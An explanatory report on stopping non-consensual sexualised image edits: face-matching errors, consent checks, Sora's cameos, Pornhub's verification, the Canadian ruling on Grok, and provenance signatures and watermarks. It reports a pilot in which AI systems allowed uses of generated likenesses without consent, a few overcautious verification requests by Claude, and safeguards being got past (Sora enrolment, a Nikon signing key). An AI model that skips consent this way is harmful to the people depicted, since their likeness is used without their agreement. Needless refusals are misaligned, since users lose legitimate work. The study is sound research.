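The network learns from pairs of photographs. Training adjusts its parameters to raise the similarity it computes for a pair when both photographs show the same person and to lower it when they show different people. After enough pairs, the network can also compare people who were not in the training data.

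A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|).

The bars stand for the length of each list, treated as an arrow in space. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way. In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers and a length of 1. Mara's enrolled photograph gives (0.8, 0.6) and her holiday photograph gives (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Another woman's photograph gives (0.96, −0.28), so its cosine with the enrolled photograph is 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60. With a threshold of 0.7, the system correctly accepts the first pair and rejects the second. With a threshold of 0.5, it would accept both pairs and misidentify the other woman as Mara.

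NIST warns that a similarity score can't be read as the probability of a match, and developers use different scales. The only way to interpret a threshold is by the errors it produces on test photographs. The false match rate is how often the system judges two different people to be the same person, and the false non-match rate is how often it fails to match two pictures of one person. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so the system's operator has to balance the two.

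### How often matching goes wrong

Face recognition systems now rarely make errors on good photographs. Slides that NIST published in April 2025 show that the false non-match rate fell over the years from 28 per cent to below 0.2 per cent, at a false match rate of one in a million. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that, as of 30 March 2026, the best system on police mugshots missed about one match in 500 at the same false match rate.

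Not every product is that good. NIST's one-to-one test covers more than 350 algorithms. One ranked just above the middle missed 1.08 per cent of matches on border-crossing photographs, again at one false match in a million, according to Biometric Update's March 2026 trade report *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

Picture quality can matter more than the choice of algorithm. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the leading mugshot system misses about one match in 30 when it compares a picture from a kiosk camera with a visa photograph. Kiosk pictures are still taken in fairly orderly conditions, with the person standing in front of a machine, while a picture from a party may have poor light, a turned head or a hand across the mouth.

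Poor pictures can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that reducing a face to 32 by 24 pixels can produce a high similarity score between two different people, and that turning the head to the side raises both kinds of error. Good algorithms can still recognize people in some very poor pictures. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms, using other pictures of himself. Several difficult pictures, including one in full profile, returned the right portrait in first place with a high score, but at least one other picture failed to return it in the first fifty results. Tests on one person can't give an error rate, but these suggest that a service can't predict reliably whether a bad photograph will be recognized.

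Error rates also differ between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that missed matches depend strongly on photography, such as underexposure of dark skin, whereas false match rates vary between groups even in pristine portraits. One likely reason is that the training data included too few faces from some groups. At a single fixed threshold, one algorithm NIST tested had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 and under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

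The direction of the gap is much less disputed than its size, which depends on the algorithm and on how finely one divides people into groups. Among the ten best systems in NIST's results from March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists calculates that false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) finds smaller differences. On real photographs from a public dataset, the highest false match rate among broad ethnic groups was 8.7 times the lowest in one system, and 2.8 to 3.6 times in seven openly available ones. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that the difference between racial groups is nearer 1.5 times in practice. Narrow groups contain fewer photographs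 and so give noisier ratios, and mislabelled photographs can inflate the false match rate for some countries.

The effect of these errors on people depends on how an editor responds to a match. If it refuses whenever a face matches an enrolled person, false matches cause wrongful refusals. Most of the evidence suggests that women, older people and people of African or Asian descent would get more of these refusals. Missed matches leave enrolled people unprotected, especially when the source image is poor. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches, which reduces wrongful refusals for that group but increases missed matches for everyone.

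### Searching a gallery

The rates so far are for comparing two faces. To find out whether an uploaded face belongs to anyone on a list, the system has to search a gallery of enrolled faces, and each person in the gallery adds another chance of a false match.

Suppose that the uploaded face belongs to nobody in a gallery of *N* people, and that the false match rate for each comparison is *f*. The chance that one comparison correctly finds no match is 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all of them do is (1 − *f*)ᴺ, so

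P(at least one false match) ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

The expected number of false matches is *Nf*. At *f* = 1 in a million, the results are as follows.

| People in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match | Expected false matches per search |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.9% | 10 |

Apple puts the chance that a stranger's face will unlock someone's phone at one in a million, but the phone compares that face with only one owner. At the same error rate, an image editor that compared each face with a million enrolled people would wrongly match most strangers to somebody.

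The composition of the gallery matters as well as its size. In an example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and there are no false matches between women and men. A search for a woman would then return 0.2 false matches on average, and a search for a man 0.008. The chance of at least one false match is about 18 per cent for a woman and 0.8 per cent for a man.

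An operator can reduce false matches by tightening the threshold. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) notes that a gallery search needs a stricter threshold than a one-to-one comparison for the same chance of a false positive. Keeping that chance at 1 per cent in a gallery of a million requires *f* to be about 1 in 100 million, which is feasible with good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best system in 2025, searching 1.6 million mugshots, returned a false match in only 0.3 per cent of searches and missed one true match in 2,000. By the formula, its false match rate was roughly 1 in 530 million. The 63 per cent in the table therefore results from one threshold setting, not a fixed limit on face recognition. But an editor's users don't upload mugshots, and on worse pictures a threshold that strict would miss many more of the people it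 is meant to protect.

The formula is also only an approximation. Some search algorithms adjust each score according to the rest of the gallery, or don't compare the face with every entry, and NIST notes that this keeps the false alarm rates of some of them stable. Measured accuracy still usually falls as galleries grow. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews several measurements, including one in which the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of gallery size as the gallery grew from 1,000 to 64,000 people. The scores of true matches barely change as a gallery grows, but the best score among the wrong people rises because a larger gallery is more likely to contain a strong lookalike.

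Relatives are the clearest exception to independence. Twins and other multiple births made up 3.2 per cent of births in the United States in 2022, according to Grother. He also quotes Apple's warning that false matches are more likely for twins and for siblings who look alike. A 2025 NIST slide deck lists twins and family members as an obstacle to finding people who have enrolled twice. Tightening the threshold does little to tell identical twins apart, because their photographs can score as high for similarity as two photographs of one person. Grother suggests that human examiners may do better on twins and siblings if the photographs are good enough, but a service that edits millions of pictures can't send each one to an examiner.

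### Whom a list of public figures protects

A gallery of a few thousand famous people produces fewer false matches than a much larger one, and it is easy to build because named photographs of celebrities are common online. Researchers have used such photographs for years. For example, MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset for training face recognition, contains ten million images of about 100,000 people. A provider could use a gallery of famous people to stop edits that a rule on nudity would miss, such as a faked picture of a minister being arrested.

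The list does nothing for Mara. When the stranger uploads her photograph, "no match" is the correct answer, and a more accurate algorithm would return it more reliably. The share of victims that such a check protects is

protected share = share of victims on the list × recall for people on the list.

If one victim in a hundred is on the list and matching recognises 99 per cent of those listed, the check protects just under 1 per cent of victims. The other 99 per cent are people nobody enrolled, such as classmates, colleagues and former partners. A benchmark of celebrities, such as Sony AI's, can't show how many victims the list leaves out.

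Deciding whom to include on the list is also difficult. A list of film stars and heads of government would leave out most of the Members of the European Parliament whom Shultz and colleagues found on deepfake sites. The company compiling the list may not know of a local councillor who is well known to the people who want to humiliate her. Some people become public figures only because a sexualised picture of them has spread. A provider can lengthen the list, but this produces more false matches. If one comparison in a million gives a false match, a list of 100,000 people would wrongly match nearly one in ten uploaded faces.

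A dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software shows how much such a filter depends on its settings. The American Civil Liberties Union found that Rekognition matched 28 members of the U.S. Congress with mugshots of other people, and a disproportionate number of the false matches involved people of colour. Amazon replied that the test had used the default confidence threshold of 80 per cent, which suited tasks like finding celebrities on social media, whereas police should use 99 per cent. An image editor that screens for celebrities could easily start from the same default, and it would then refuse to edit some users' own portraits because they faintly resemble someone famous.

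Protecting only famous people may still be better than protecting no one, and a provider can combine a list of famous people with a blanket rule against sexualising edits of any lifelike person. That rule already covers celebrities without identifying them, so the list adds protection only against edits the rule allows.

### What it would take to enrol everyone

A provider might try to close the gap by enrolling the whole population. India's Aadhaar identity system holds biometric data on more than 1.4 billion people, and *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) uses it to illustrate how much larger real deployments are than academic tests, which typically involve thousands of people. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 1.4 billion faces would return about 1,400 wrong people on average. Reducing the chance of any false match to 1 per cent would require a rate of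 about 1 in 140 billion, far lower than any measured on ordinary snapshots.

The legal obstacles are at least as serious. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats biometric data used to identify someone as a special category, which organisations may process only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to obtain a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. A provider that wanted to protect people from edits they hadn't agreed to would therefore often need their agreement first, and many of them have never heard of the service.

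Even a lawful database would create new risks. Clearview, a face recognition company, claims to have collected more than 70 billion face images from the internet, and police forces use its software to identify strangers. A gallery built to protect people from image editors could serve the same purpose if its owner changed policy, a government demanded access or someone stole it. Theft would be hard to remedy because people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. Storing only embeddings, without the photographs, reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it, because anyone with the software that produced an embedding can use it to find the same person in other pictures.

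People outside the gallery would be affected too. The service would have to compute an embedding for every face that users upload, including those of friends and bystanders who never dealt with it. Mistaken matches could also harm people outside the editor if the provider passed them on. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that staff confronted or expelled customers because of bad matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators later barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Wrongly refusing to edit a picture is much milder than searching someone in a shop, but a provider that records who was matched and reports users to others risks more serious harm of this kind.

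A smaller, voluntary gallery avoids much of this. If Mara enrols her face so that services refuse to edit it, or so that she can show she is the person in a picture, she has agreed to that use of her biometric data. But the gallery protects only people who join, and those who would benefit most may not know they need to.

### People recognisable without a match

Face matching also needs a usable face. A photograph may show someone from behind, in deep shadow, or with the top of the head outside the frame. If the system detects no face, it has nothing to embed and reports no match, which a carelessly designed system could treat as a sign that no real person is at risk.

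People who know the woman pictured may recognise her even when software cannot. Grother notes that software is far better than humans at comparing unfamiliar faces, but that humans may be better with people they know well. This matters because the harm from a sexualised picture often occurs among relatives, classmates and colleagues, who can recognise a hairstyle, a way of standing or a jacket even when the face is too blurred for a search to succeed.

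Tattoos and scars can also identify a person, as can birthmarks, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act mentions. NIST evaluates tattoo matching separately from face recognition, and a face embedding contains no information about an arm. A provider could add a tattoo search, but it would need a gallery of private people's bodies, which would raise the same objections as a gallery of faces, and perhaps stronger ones.

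Sometimes a person can be identified only from the context of a picture. A small office, a legible number plate on a nearby car or a name on the back of a team shirt can be enough for anyone who knows the place to work out who is pictured. So can a caption added after the picture has left the editing software. A multimodal monitor might detect a name or a number plate, but it couldn't determine that only one woman works at the desk by the window. Person detection doesn't need that information, and it can find a lifelike body even when no face is visible.

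## Verifying that the depicted person has consented

When Mara wants to edit her own holiday photograph, a service can compare a live picture of the person making the request with the face in the photograph, without searching a gallery to identify her. This should distinguish Mara from a stranger who copied the photograph. But it can't confirm that her partner has her permission to edit it, and it doesn't record what she has agreed to.

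### What a consent check needs

A full check requires matching the face in the picture to a living person, then confirming that this person has given permission that covers this edit and is still in force.

Proof of identity usually means a government document, which gives the service a name and an age and helps the police trace the user. In *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (2025), Ostrovsky quotes Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard, who favours requiring verified identification on such platforms. Heiding says this makes users accountable but acknowledges that it reduces their anonymity. For a self-edit, the service needs the document mainly to confirm that Mara is an adult, since her face already shows that she is the woman in the picture.

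The live capture is a picture or short video taken during the request, with a liveness check meant to rule out a photograph held up to the camera. The service has to compare the capture with both the source image and the identity document, because a stranger with a valid passport will match that passport without being Mara.

The permission has to name the use. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) calls this requirement "scope" and divides it into the purpose, channel, duration and form of use that the person has permitted. A box marked "I consent to edits" would not record enough of this detail.

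An expiry date matters most when someone gives a standing permission, such as letting a friend use her likeness for a year. If she approves a single edit, the permission can lapse once the service has made that edit. She also needs a way to withdraw permission before it expires. Withdrawal can stop further edits and require the service to delete its copies, but it can't retrieve a picture that someone has already downloaded.

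### One person, a couple and a group

To edit a photograph of herself, Mara uploads it and describes the change. The service finds the face that the edit would affect, asks her for a live capture and compares the two. If the faces match and she is an adult, the service shows her what she is approving and records her answer for that edit only.

How reliable does the live check have to be? If an abusive edit is as bad as twenty wrongful refusals, as in the earlier example, the service should allow the edit only when the odds of consent are better than 20 to 1. Write *g* for the share of genuine users who pass the check and *s* for the share of impostors who pass. Then

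odds of consent after a pass = odds before the check × *g* ÷ *s*.

Suppose that 95 per cent of people pass the check when they are the person depicted. If half of all requests come from the person depicted, the check is good enough as long as fewer than 4.75 per cent of impostors pass. If only one request in ten does, the limit falls to about 0.5 per cent. Modern face matching easily meets both limits when the impostor is a random stranger who just looks into the camera. An impostor who sets out to imitate Mara is harder to stop, and a low false match rate on ordinary photographs doesn't show how often that would work.

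Now suppose the photograph shows Mara with her partner, who uploads it and passes a live check against one of the two faces. If the service accepted a match to any face in the picture, the partner could use it to undress Mara, so the service has to match the person whose appearance the edit changes. If that is Mara, the service must show her the proposed edit, ask her directly, and verify her with her own live capture. If the edit puts both of them in a sexual scene, both have to agree.

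No camera check can establish that the depicted woman agreed freely. Her partner could be standing beside her, insisting that she accept, and the record would still show a matching face and specific permission. A service could make this pressure less effective by contacting her separately, waiting a day before making the edit and letting her withdraw without telling her partner.

If a photograph shows Mara with seven colleagues and the edit affects only her, the service might ask only her for consent, though the others may object to appearing beside a sexualised figure. Suppose it asks all eight, they all agree, and each genuine person passes the live check 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All eight would pass with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent, so about a third of fully consensual requests would fail at the first attempt. More would fail because some colleagues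 are hard to reach or have their faces turned away in the photograph. Cropping the picture to the people who have agreed would often be easier.

### Sora's consent-based likenesses

OpenAI took a simpler approach in Sora, a video app it launched on 30 September 2025 with the Sora 2 model. Users could enrol their own face and voice as a "cameo", a feature OpenAI later renamed "characters", and then let friends put them into generated videos. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), people had to follow a series of instructions to authenticate themselves when enrolling. The enrolment recording supplied both the likeness and the evidence of consent, so there was no separate source image to match against it.

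OpenAI at first restricted all video uploads and uploads of images featuring a photorealistic person, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). It also set out to block videos of real people unless those people had opted in through a cameo. This is stricter than checking each photograph for consent, because someone with a copied picture of Mara isn't supposed to be able to use it at all.

OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes how people could decide who used their likeness, revoke access at any time, and see and delete every video that included it, even other users' drafts. At first, as 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* points out, they had almost no say over what those users did with their likeness. By March 2026 they could turn on stricter limits, for example on major changes to their appearance and on embarrassing situations.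 The limit on embarrassing situations is one of the few controls that target degrading content even when it isn't sexual, though OpenAI published no measurement of how well it worked.

OpenAI used a separate filter to block nudity, even when a person had given permission to use their likeness. In tests of sexual content involving a likeness, OpenAI reports that the filter blocked 98.4 per cent of unsafe videos and allowed 97.6 per cent of harmless ones. These figures measure how well the filter recognised sexual content, not how often the cameo process enrolled the wrong person.

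Ostrovsky reports on the best-known test of enrolment, in which Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, got past Sora's protections against impersonation within 24 hours. It succeeded with every person it tried to imitate, all of them executives, entertainers or other notable people. OpenAI replied that it was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse and that the researchers had built a sophisticated deepfake system for the purpose. The test shows that a determined impostor could pass, but it can't be used to estimate *s*, because Reality Defender sells a remedy for this problem and the report doesn't give the number of people it imitated.

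If an impostor enrols Mara's face, the later safeguards fail too, because the impostor's account controls the likeness. The impostor decides who may use it and receives the drafts for review, and Mara may not know that she has anything to revoke.

OpenAI later relaxed the limit on photographs. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) says users could upload pictures of family and friends if they attested that those people had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to videos made from these pictures than to characters, which was sensible because an attestation is only the uploader's word.

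A day after that document was published, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to close the Sora app to narrow its focus and save resources, including scarce computing power. Nothing in that explanation suggests that the consent feature caused the closure. The app and website shut on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for developers' access to the model.

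### Performers on adult sites

Pornography sites have faced the couple's problem for much longer, with recordings instead of edits. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Aylo (formerly MindGeek)’s Compliance with PIPEDA* (2024) examines whether the company behind Pornhub complied with Canada's privacy law for businesses. In 2015, the complainant's ex-boyfriend uploaded an intimate video of the two of them. She had felt pressured to make it, and he had told her he would keep it private. The site relied on his statement that everyone in the video had consented. She later hired a takedown service, which sought the removal of more than 700 copies from over 80 websites.

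Since December 2020, Pornhub has required uploaders to verify themselves with a government identity document and a live face scan, which are matched by Yoti, an identity-checking company. This shows fairly reliably who is uploading, but it wouldn't have protected the complainant, because her ex-boyfriend could have passed the check as himself. For free videos in which the uploader appeared, Pornhub still didn't routinely ask for documents from the other people shown.

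Uploaders who didn't appear in a free video had to hold identity documents for everyone who did and produce them within two weeks, while the video was already online. One of the company's directors estimated that uploaders failed to produce the documents in about 70 per cent of cases. The company later attributed the figure to an audit and argued that many legitimate uploaders don't answer such requests. The Commissioner found its account of the audit not credible, partly because the director had given the estimate months before the audit finished. Without the documents, the company had no evidence that the people shown had agreed to the video, although a missing document doesn't prove that anyone objected.

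Human review couldn't establish consent either. Moderators checked up to 500 videos a day for signs of distress, intoxication or other reasons to doubt consent. But as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes, someone may consent to sex and to being filmed without agreeing to publication, and the recording may not show the difference. The Commissioner concluded that the company had to obtain express consent directly from each person, and has since asked the Federal Court to enforce this requirement.

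Pornhub tightened its rules from 23 January 2024, requiring proof of consent, such as a signed release, as well as identity documents whenever a performer's account added someone new, according to Gizmodo's *Pornhub Has a New Kink*. Unlike an identity document, a signed release can name the permitted use. But if the uploader supplies both, the other person may never deal with the site. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, argued that people intent on exploitation could easily manipulate the forms.

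The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced a proposed settlement in September 2025 that would require the company to verify that everyone shown is an adult and consented to the sexual conduct and to the content's production and publication. 404 Media noted that the company already did much of what the order required. UK Feminista's *Campaign win!* (2026) reports that the British government proposed powers in April 2026 to make pornography sites verify performers' age and permission and let performers withdraw consent. The government left the decision on whether and how to use those powers to a review.

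Even verifying every performer can miss coercion, because someone under threat can show a genuine passport and sign a release. According to a British review of pornography quoted by the UK Government, performers face a high risk of exploitation, coercion and violence, so sites should have to check consent and honour its withdrawal.

The checks also create a risk, because they leave a site holding identity documents linked to sexual material. The FTC alleged that Pornhub's operator kept performers' data indefinitely, didn't encrypt it and failed to limit access to it. An image editor that verified consent for intimate edits would hold similar data. It could reduce the risk by deleting the live capture after the match and keeping only a record of the result, but it would then have less evidence if someone later disputed that result.

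### Opting out by face

A likeness registry lets people opt out of edits by enrolling their faces, and the service refuses any source image or output that matches. If Mara enrolled, she wouldn't have to answer each request, and a stranger's claim to have her permission wouldn't override her refusal. A likeness-detection scheme makes the same comparison after publication and alerts enrolled people when a picture resembling them appears.

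A match shows only that two faces are similar, and registry matching is prone to the same errors as gallery searches. The lack of a match doesn't mean the person has given permission, since the registry covers only people who have joined.

Someone might also make the opposite kind of false claim from impersonation in Sora, by enrolling another person's face to block that person's lawful pictures or to receive alerts about them. A registry therefore needs a live check at enrolment. Even with that check, relatives who look alike may give conflicting instructions. If one identical twin permits an edit and the other forbids it, the registry can't tell from the face alone whose choice applies.

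Such schemes would be safer if they stored fewer faces. Ren cites a 2026 proposal by Awan and Collomosse to support likeness claims in provenance records with zero-knowledge proofs about face embeddings. Such a proof would establish that two embeddings are close enough to count as the same face, without revealing the embeddings themselves. That could help Mara show that a generated picture resembles her, but showing whether she allowed the picture would require separate evidence.

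### What models do with a consent record

Even if a reliable consent record reaches the model that decides whether to allow an edit, the model might not follow it. Ren, at Singapore Management University, tested this in November 2026 with pictures of one consenting person, the researcher. The pilot had 1,014 runs on the web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi.

The systems received the consent record as text, so they didn't have to infer consent from a face. The test didn't check whether the record was genuine. In the requests, a fictional company's marketing team wanted to use the likeness as a speaker portrait in a conference programme or in a paid skincare advertisement. None of the requests were sexual. The systems returned decisions or written material, not images.

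In most runs, the prompt stated a rule that a valid authorisation from the person shown must cover the purpose and time of the use. The system had to allow the use, block it or ask for verification. In a second task without the rule, it had to write instructions for generating an advertising image and a caption, with the record attached for reference. The table gives results from the main block of runs with the rule and the matching test without it.

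| Consent record supplied | Allowed, with the rule | Wrote the material, without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Granted for this purpose | 60 of 60 | 15 of 15 |
| None found | 0 of 60 | 4 of 15 |
| Refused | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
| Granted for a different purpose only | 0 of 60 | 3 of 15 |
| Granted, then withdrawn | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
| None found, but the requester claims spoken permission | 0 of 60 | 5 of 15 |

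With the rule, there were no false allows in the first experiment's 540 unauthorised runs, 300 of which are in the table. The others cover a more conversational wording, a repeat in Chinese on Qwen and Kimi, and an edited version of the photograph. The 540 runs repeat a few records with three pictures of one person, so they are much weaker evidence about other people and other requests than 540 independent trials would be. Zero false allows in that many independent trials would make a true error rate above about 0.6 per cent unlikely.

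When no record existed or the requester claimed spoken permission, ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 runs, Claude in 12, and the other three systems in 5 to 7 each. In the remaining runs, they blocked the request. Both responses prevent the use, but only a request for verification gives someone like Mara's partner a way to get a proper record.

Without the rule, the systems complied in 12 of 75 unauthorised runs. Nine of these were ChatGPT runs, and each time it added a caveat about the licence, which offers little protection because the requester still gets the finished material. None of the systems complied after an explicit refusal or a withdrawal. This suggests that a clear no affects their default behaviour, but that they are less consistent when consent is missing, too narrow or merely asserted. Ren treats the judgements in this task as exploratory because a single person made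 the final ones, starting from an AI agent's suggestions.

The second experiment added a provenance record, which stated where the image came from. Half of the runs used a photograph, with a record describing a camera capture. The rest used a lifelike portrait that ChatGPT had generated from that photograph, with a record describing it as AI-generated. All the runs in the next table included the rule and none had a consent record, so the correct number of allows was always zero.

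| Provenance record supplied | Photograph | AI-generated likeness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 15 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 29 |
| Origin of the image | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 30 |
| Origin, with the requester as copyright holder of the file | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 8 of 30 |

All 13 false allows involved the generated portrait. In each, the system treated the portrait as not depicting a real person because it was AI-generated, and so didn't apply the rule on likenesses. In nine of them, it also correctly reported that the consent record did not authorise the use, but treated consent as unnecessary. Every system except Claude made this mistake at least once.

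In the earlier case of the generated face that closely resembled Mara, an accurate "synthetic" label made the decision worse, because the systems treated it as settling whether a real person was involved. Copyright causes a similar confusion, since owning the file doesn't give anyone the right to use the face in it. However, the rise from five allow decisions to eight could easily be chance. The contrast between the photograph and the generated portrait is more convincing, but it rests on one generated picture and repeated runs with the same text.

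An explicit refusal was much more reliable. When one was on file, no system allowed the use in any of 60 runs, 30 with a provenance record and 30 without. When Ren removed the rule but kept the provenance record, the systems wrote the advertising material in 16 of 30 runs with no consent record, but in only one of 30 with a refusal on file. However, people who have never heard of the service will not have a refusal on file.

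The pilot also produced two wrongful refusals, counted strictly. In both, Claude asked for verification although permission was on record, because the record didn't establish whose likeness the generated portrait showed or whether the portrait predated the permission. Those are reasonable questions for a real service. Ren recommends establishing whose likeness an image shows before considering where it came from, and writing the rule to cover every depiction of an identifiable person, generated or not. Neither change would help if the consent record were false.

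### Who has to ask

X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had no process for obtaining consent from the real people whose photographs Grok's users were sexualising. There was therefore no consent record to check. The companies argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. xAI said the person who typed the prompt was the one using the depicted person's information. The companies also described this use as personal and artistic, and argued that they therefore had no duty to ask for consent.

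The Commissioner rejected this in findings of June 2026. Users supplied the prompts and pictures, but the companies collected them and turned them into sexualised images with a commercial tool they had built and hosted. The images counted as the depicted person's information even though the body was invented. The companies also needed that person's express consent, because the material was sensitive, carried a risk of serious harm and went far beyond what people expect when they post an ordinary photograph. Mara's public profile therefore did not count as her consent.

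The Commissioner accepted that checking consent may be impractical on a general-purpose service. But this difficulty didn't reduce the companies' obligations, including the obligation to obtain consent, particularly since it resulted from their own decisions about how to build and release the tool.

X and xAI disagreed with the findings. They pointed to new safeguards against sexualised images and said they were taking all reasonable steps. The Commissioner welcomed the safeguards but found that the companies hadn't shown the measures were effective, and left the complaint unresolved.

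## Tracing where the source photograph came from

The photograph was taken on Mara's phone. She posted it, and the stranger copied it from her profile and uploaded it to the service. A service that could trace this history might judge the request better than it can from the image and prompt alone, without asking Mara for anything. It could look for a signed record attached to the file, an invisible mark in the pixels, a match on a list of known images, or the account that first posted the photograph.

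Developers designed most of these signals for purposes other than checking the source image in an edit request. OpenAI's September system card, for example, presents signed records and watermarks as ways to label the pictures that ChatGPT produces, and it covers the checks used to refuse requests under a separate heading.

### Signed records from cameras and editing programs

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it writes a short record that includes details such as the device and the time. It adds a cryptographic hash of the file, a string of characters that changes if the hashed data changes at all. The camera signs the record with a secret key, and a certificate connects that key to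 the manufacturer. An editing program can later add its own signed entry. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signatures.

If Mara's phone is a Pixel 10, her original file has such a record. According to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026), the Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to attach these "Content Credentials" in its built-in camera app. Leica, Nikon and Sony support them in some cameras. A valid record suggests that the camera photographed a real scene, so a lifelike woman in the picture is probably real, although the camera would attach the same kind of record to a photo of a poster. The record doesn't identify her or show that she has agreed to anything. If it survived the copying, the stranger's copy would carry the same record as Mara's file.

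A photograph's provenance data often won't survive. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists ordinary ways files lose it, including uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots. Google said in May that Instagram would start labelling camera-captured pictures that have credentials. That helps people who view Mara's photograph on Instagram, but an editor can use the record only if it remains in the copy the stranger saved.

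A surviving record can also be wrong. A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has altered the signed statements since. It doesn't show that the statements are true, as Nemecek, He and colleagues point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026).

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the standard fails to achieve its own security goals. The researchers, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the U.S. National Security Agency and a forensics firm, studied versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification. One problem is that the specification doesn't require programs that check credentials to find out whether a manufacturer has revoked a certificate. After someone showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked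 the camera's certificate in November 2025. When the researchers later checked such an image, Adobe's tool still reported the signature as valid and another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

They also found that they could replace the timestamp on a signed picture without detection. The Pixel 10 Pro's signature doesn't protect the recorded location, so they changed it on a picture from that phone, and a checking tool displayed the false location. Certificates can also expire. A picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. C2PA certifies products largely on the basis of what their makers report, without examining how the products work.

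Golaszewski and colleagues are mainly concerned with journalism, courts and financial disclosures, where a forged camera signature could make people believe in an event that never happened. The same forgery does less damage in an image editor, where it would make an invented person look real and probably lead the editor to refuse a legitimate request. It is worse for an editor if a real photograph's record describes it as AI-generated, and fixing the certificates would not prevent a signer from writing that. The weak timestamps could matter if a service wanted to check whether a photograph was taken before permission to edit it was given.

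The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, adopted some of the changes that Golaszewski and colleagues suggested. The researchers report that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They describe C2PA as promising but not yet ready for high-stakes uses.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive when the attached record doesn't. The most widely used watermark for generated images is Google's SynthID. After a generator finishes a picture, an encoder network changes the pixels too slightly for people to see. A matching decoder network later scores a picture for whether the pattern is there, and the operator chooses the score that counts as a detection. The pattern can also carry data, and the version that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image.

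In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested this partner version on 10,000 photographs after 30 kinds of ordinary change, such as compression and colour adjustment. They set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures would be wrongly identified as marked.

| Watermark | Detected after changes of random strength | Detected after changes at their most severe |
|---|---|---|
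| SynthID, partner version | 99.98% | 99.72% |
| Best of the others tested | 90.62% | 83.37% |

SynthID was still detected 98.06 per cent of the time under the hardest category of changes at the most severe strength. At this threshold, a million unmarked photographs would produce about 1,000 false detections, a far lower error rate than that of detectors that look for traces of generation.

However, Google ran this test on its own product, and the figures cover everyday changes, not deliberate attempts to remove or forge the mark. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and say they have tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Other companies' marks may be less durable. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed some altered copies of images made with Meta's own tools, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all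 to spot AI images, video, audio*.

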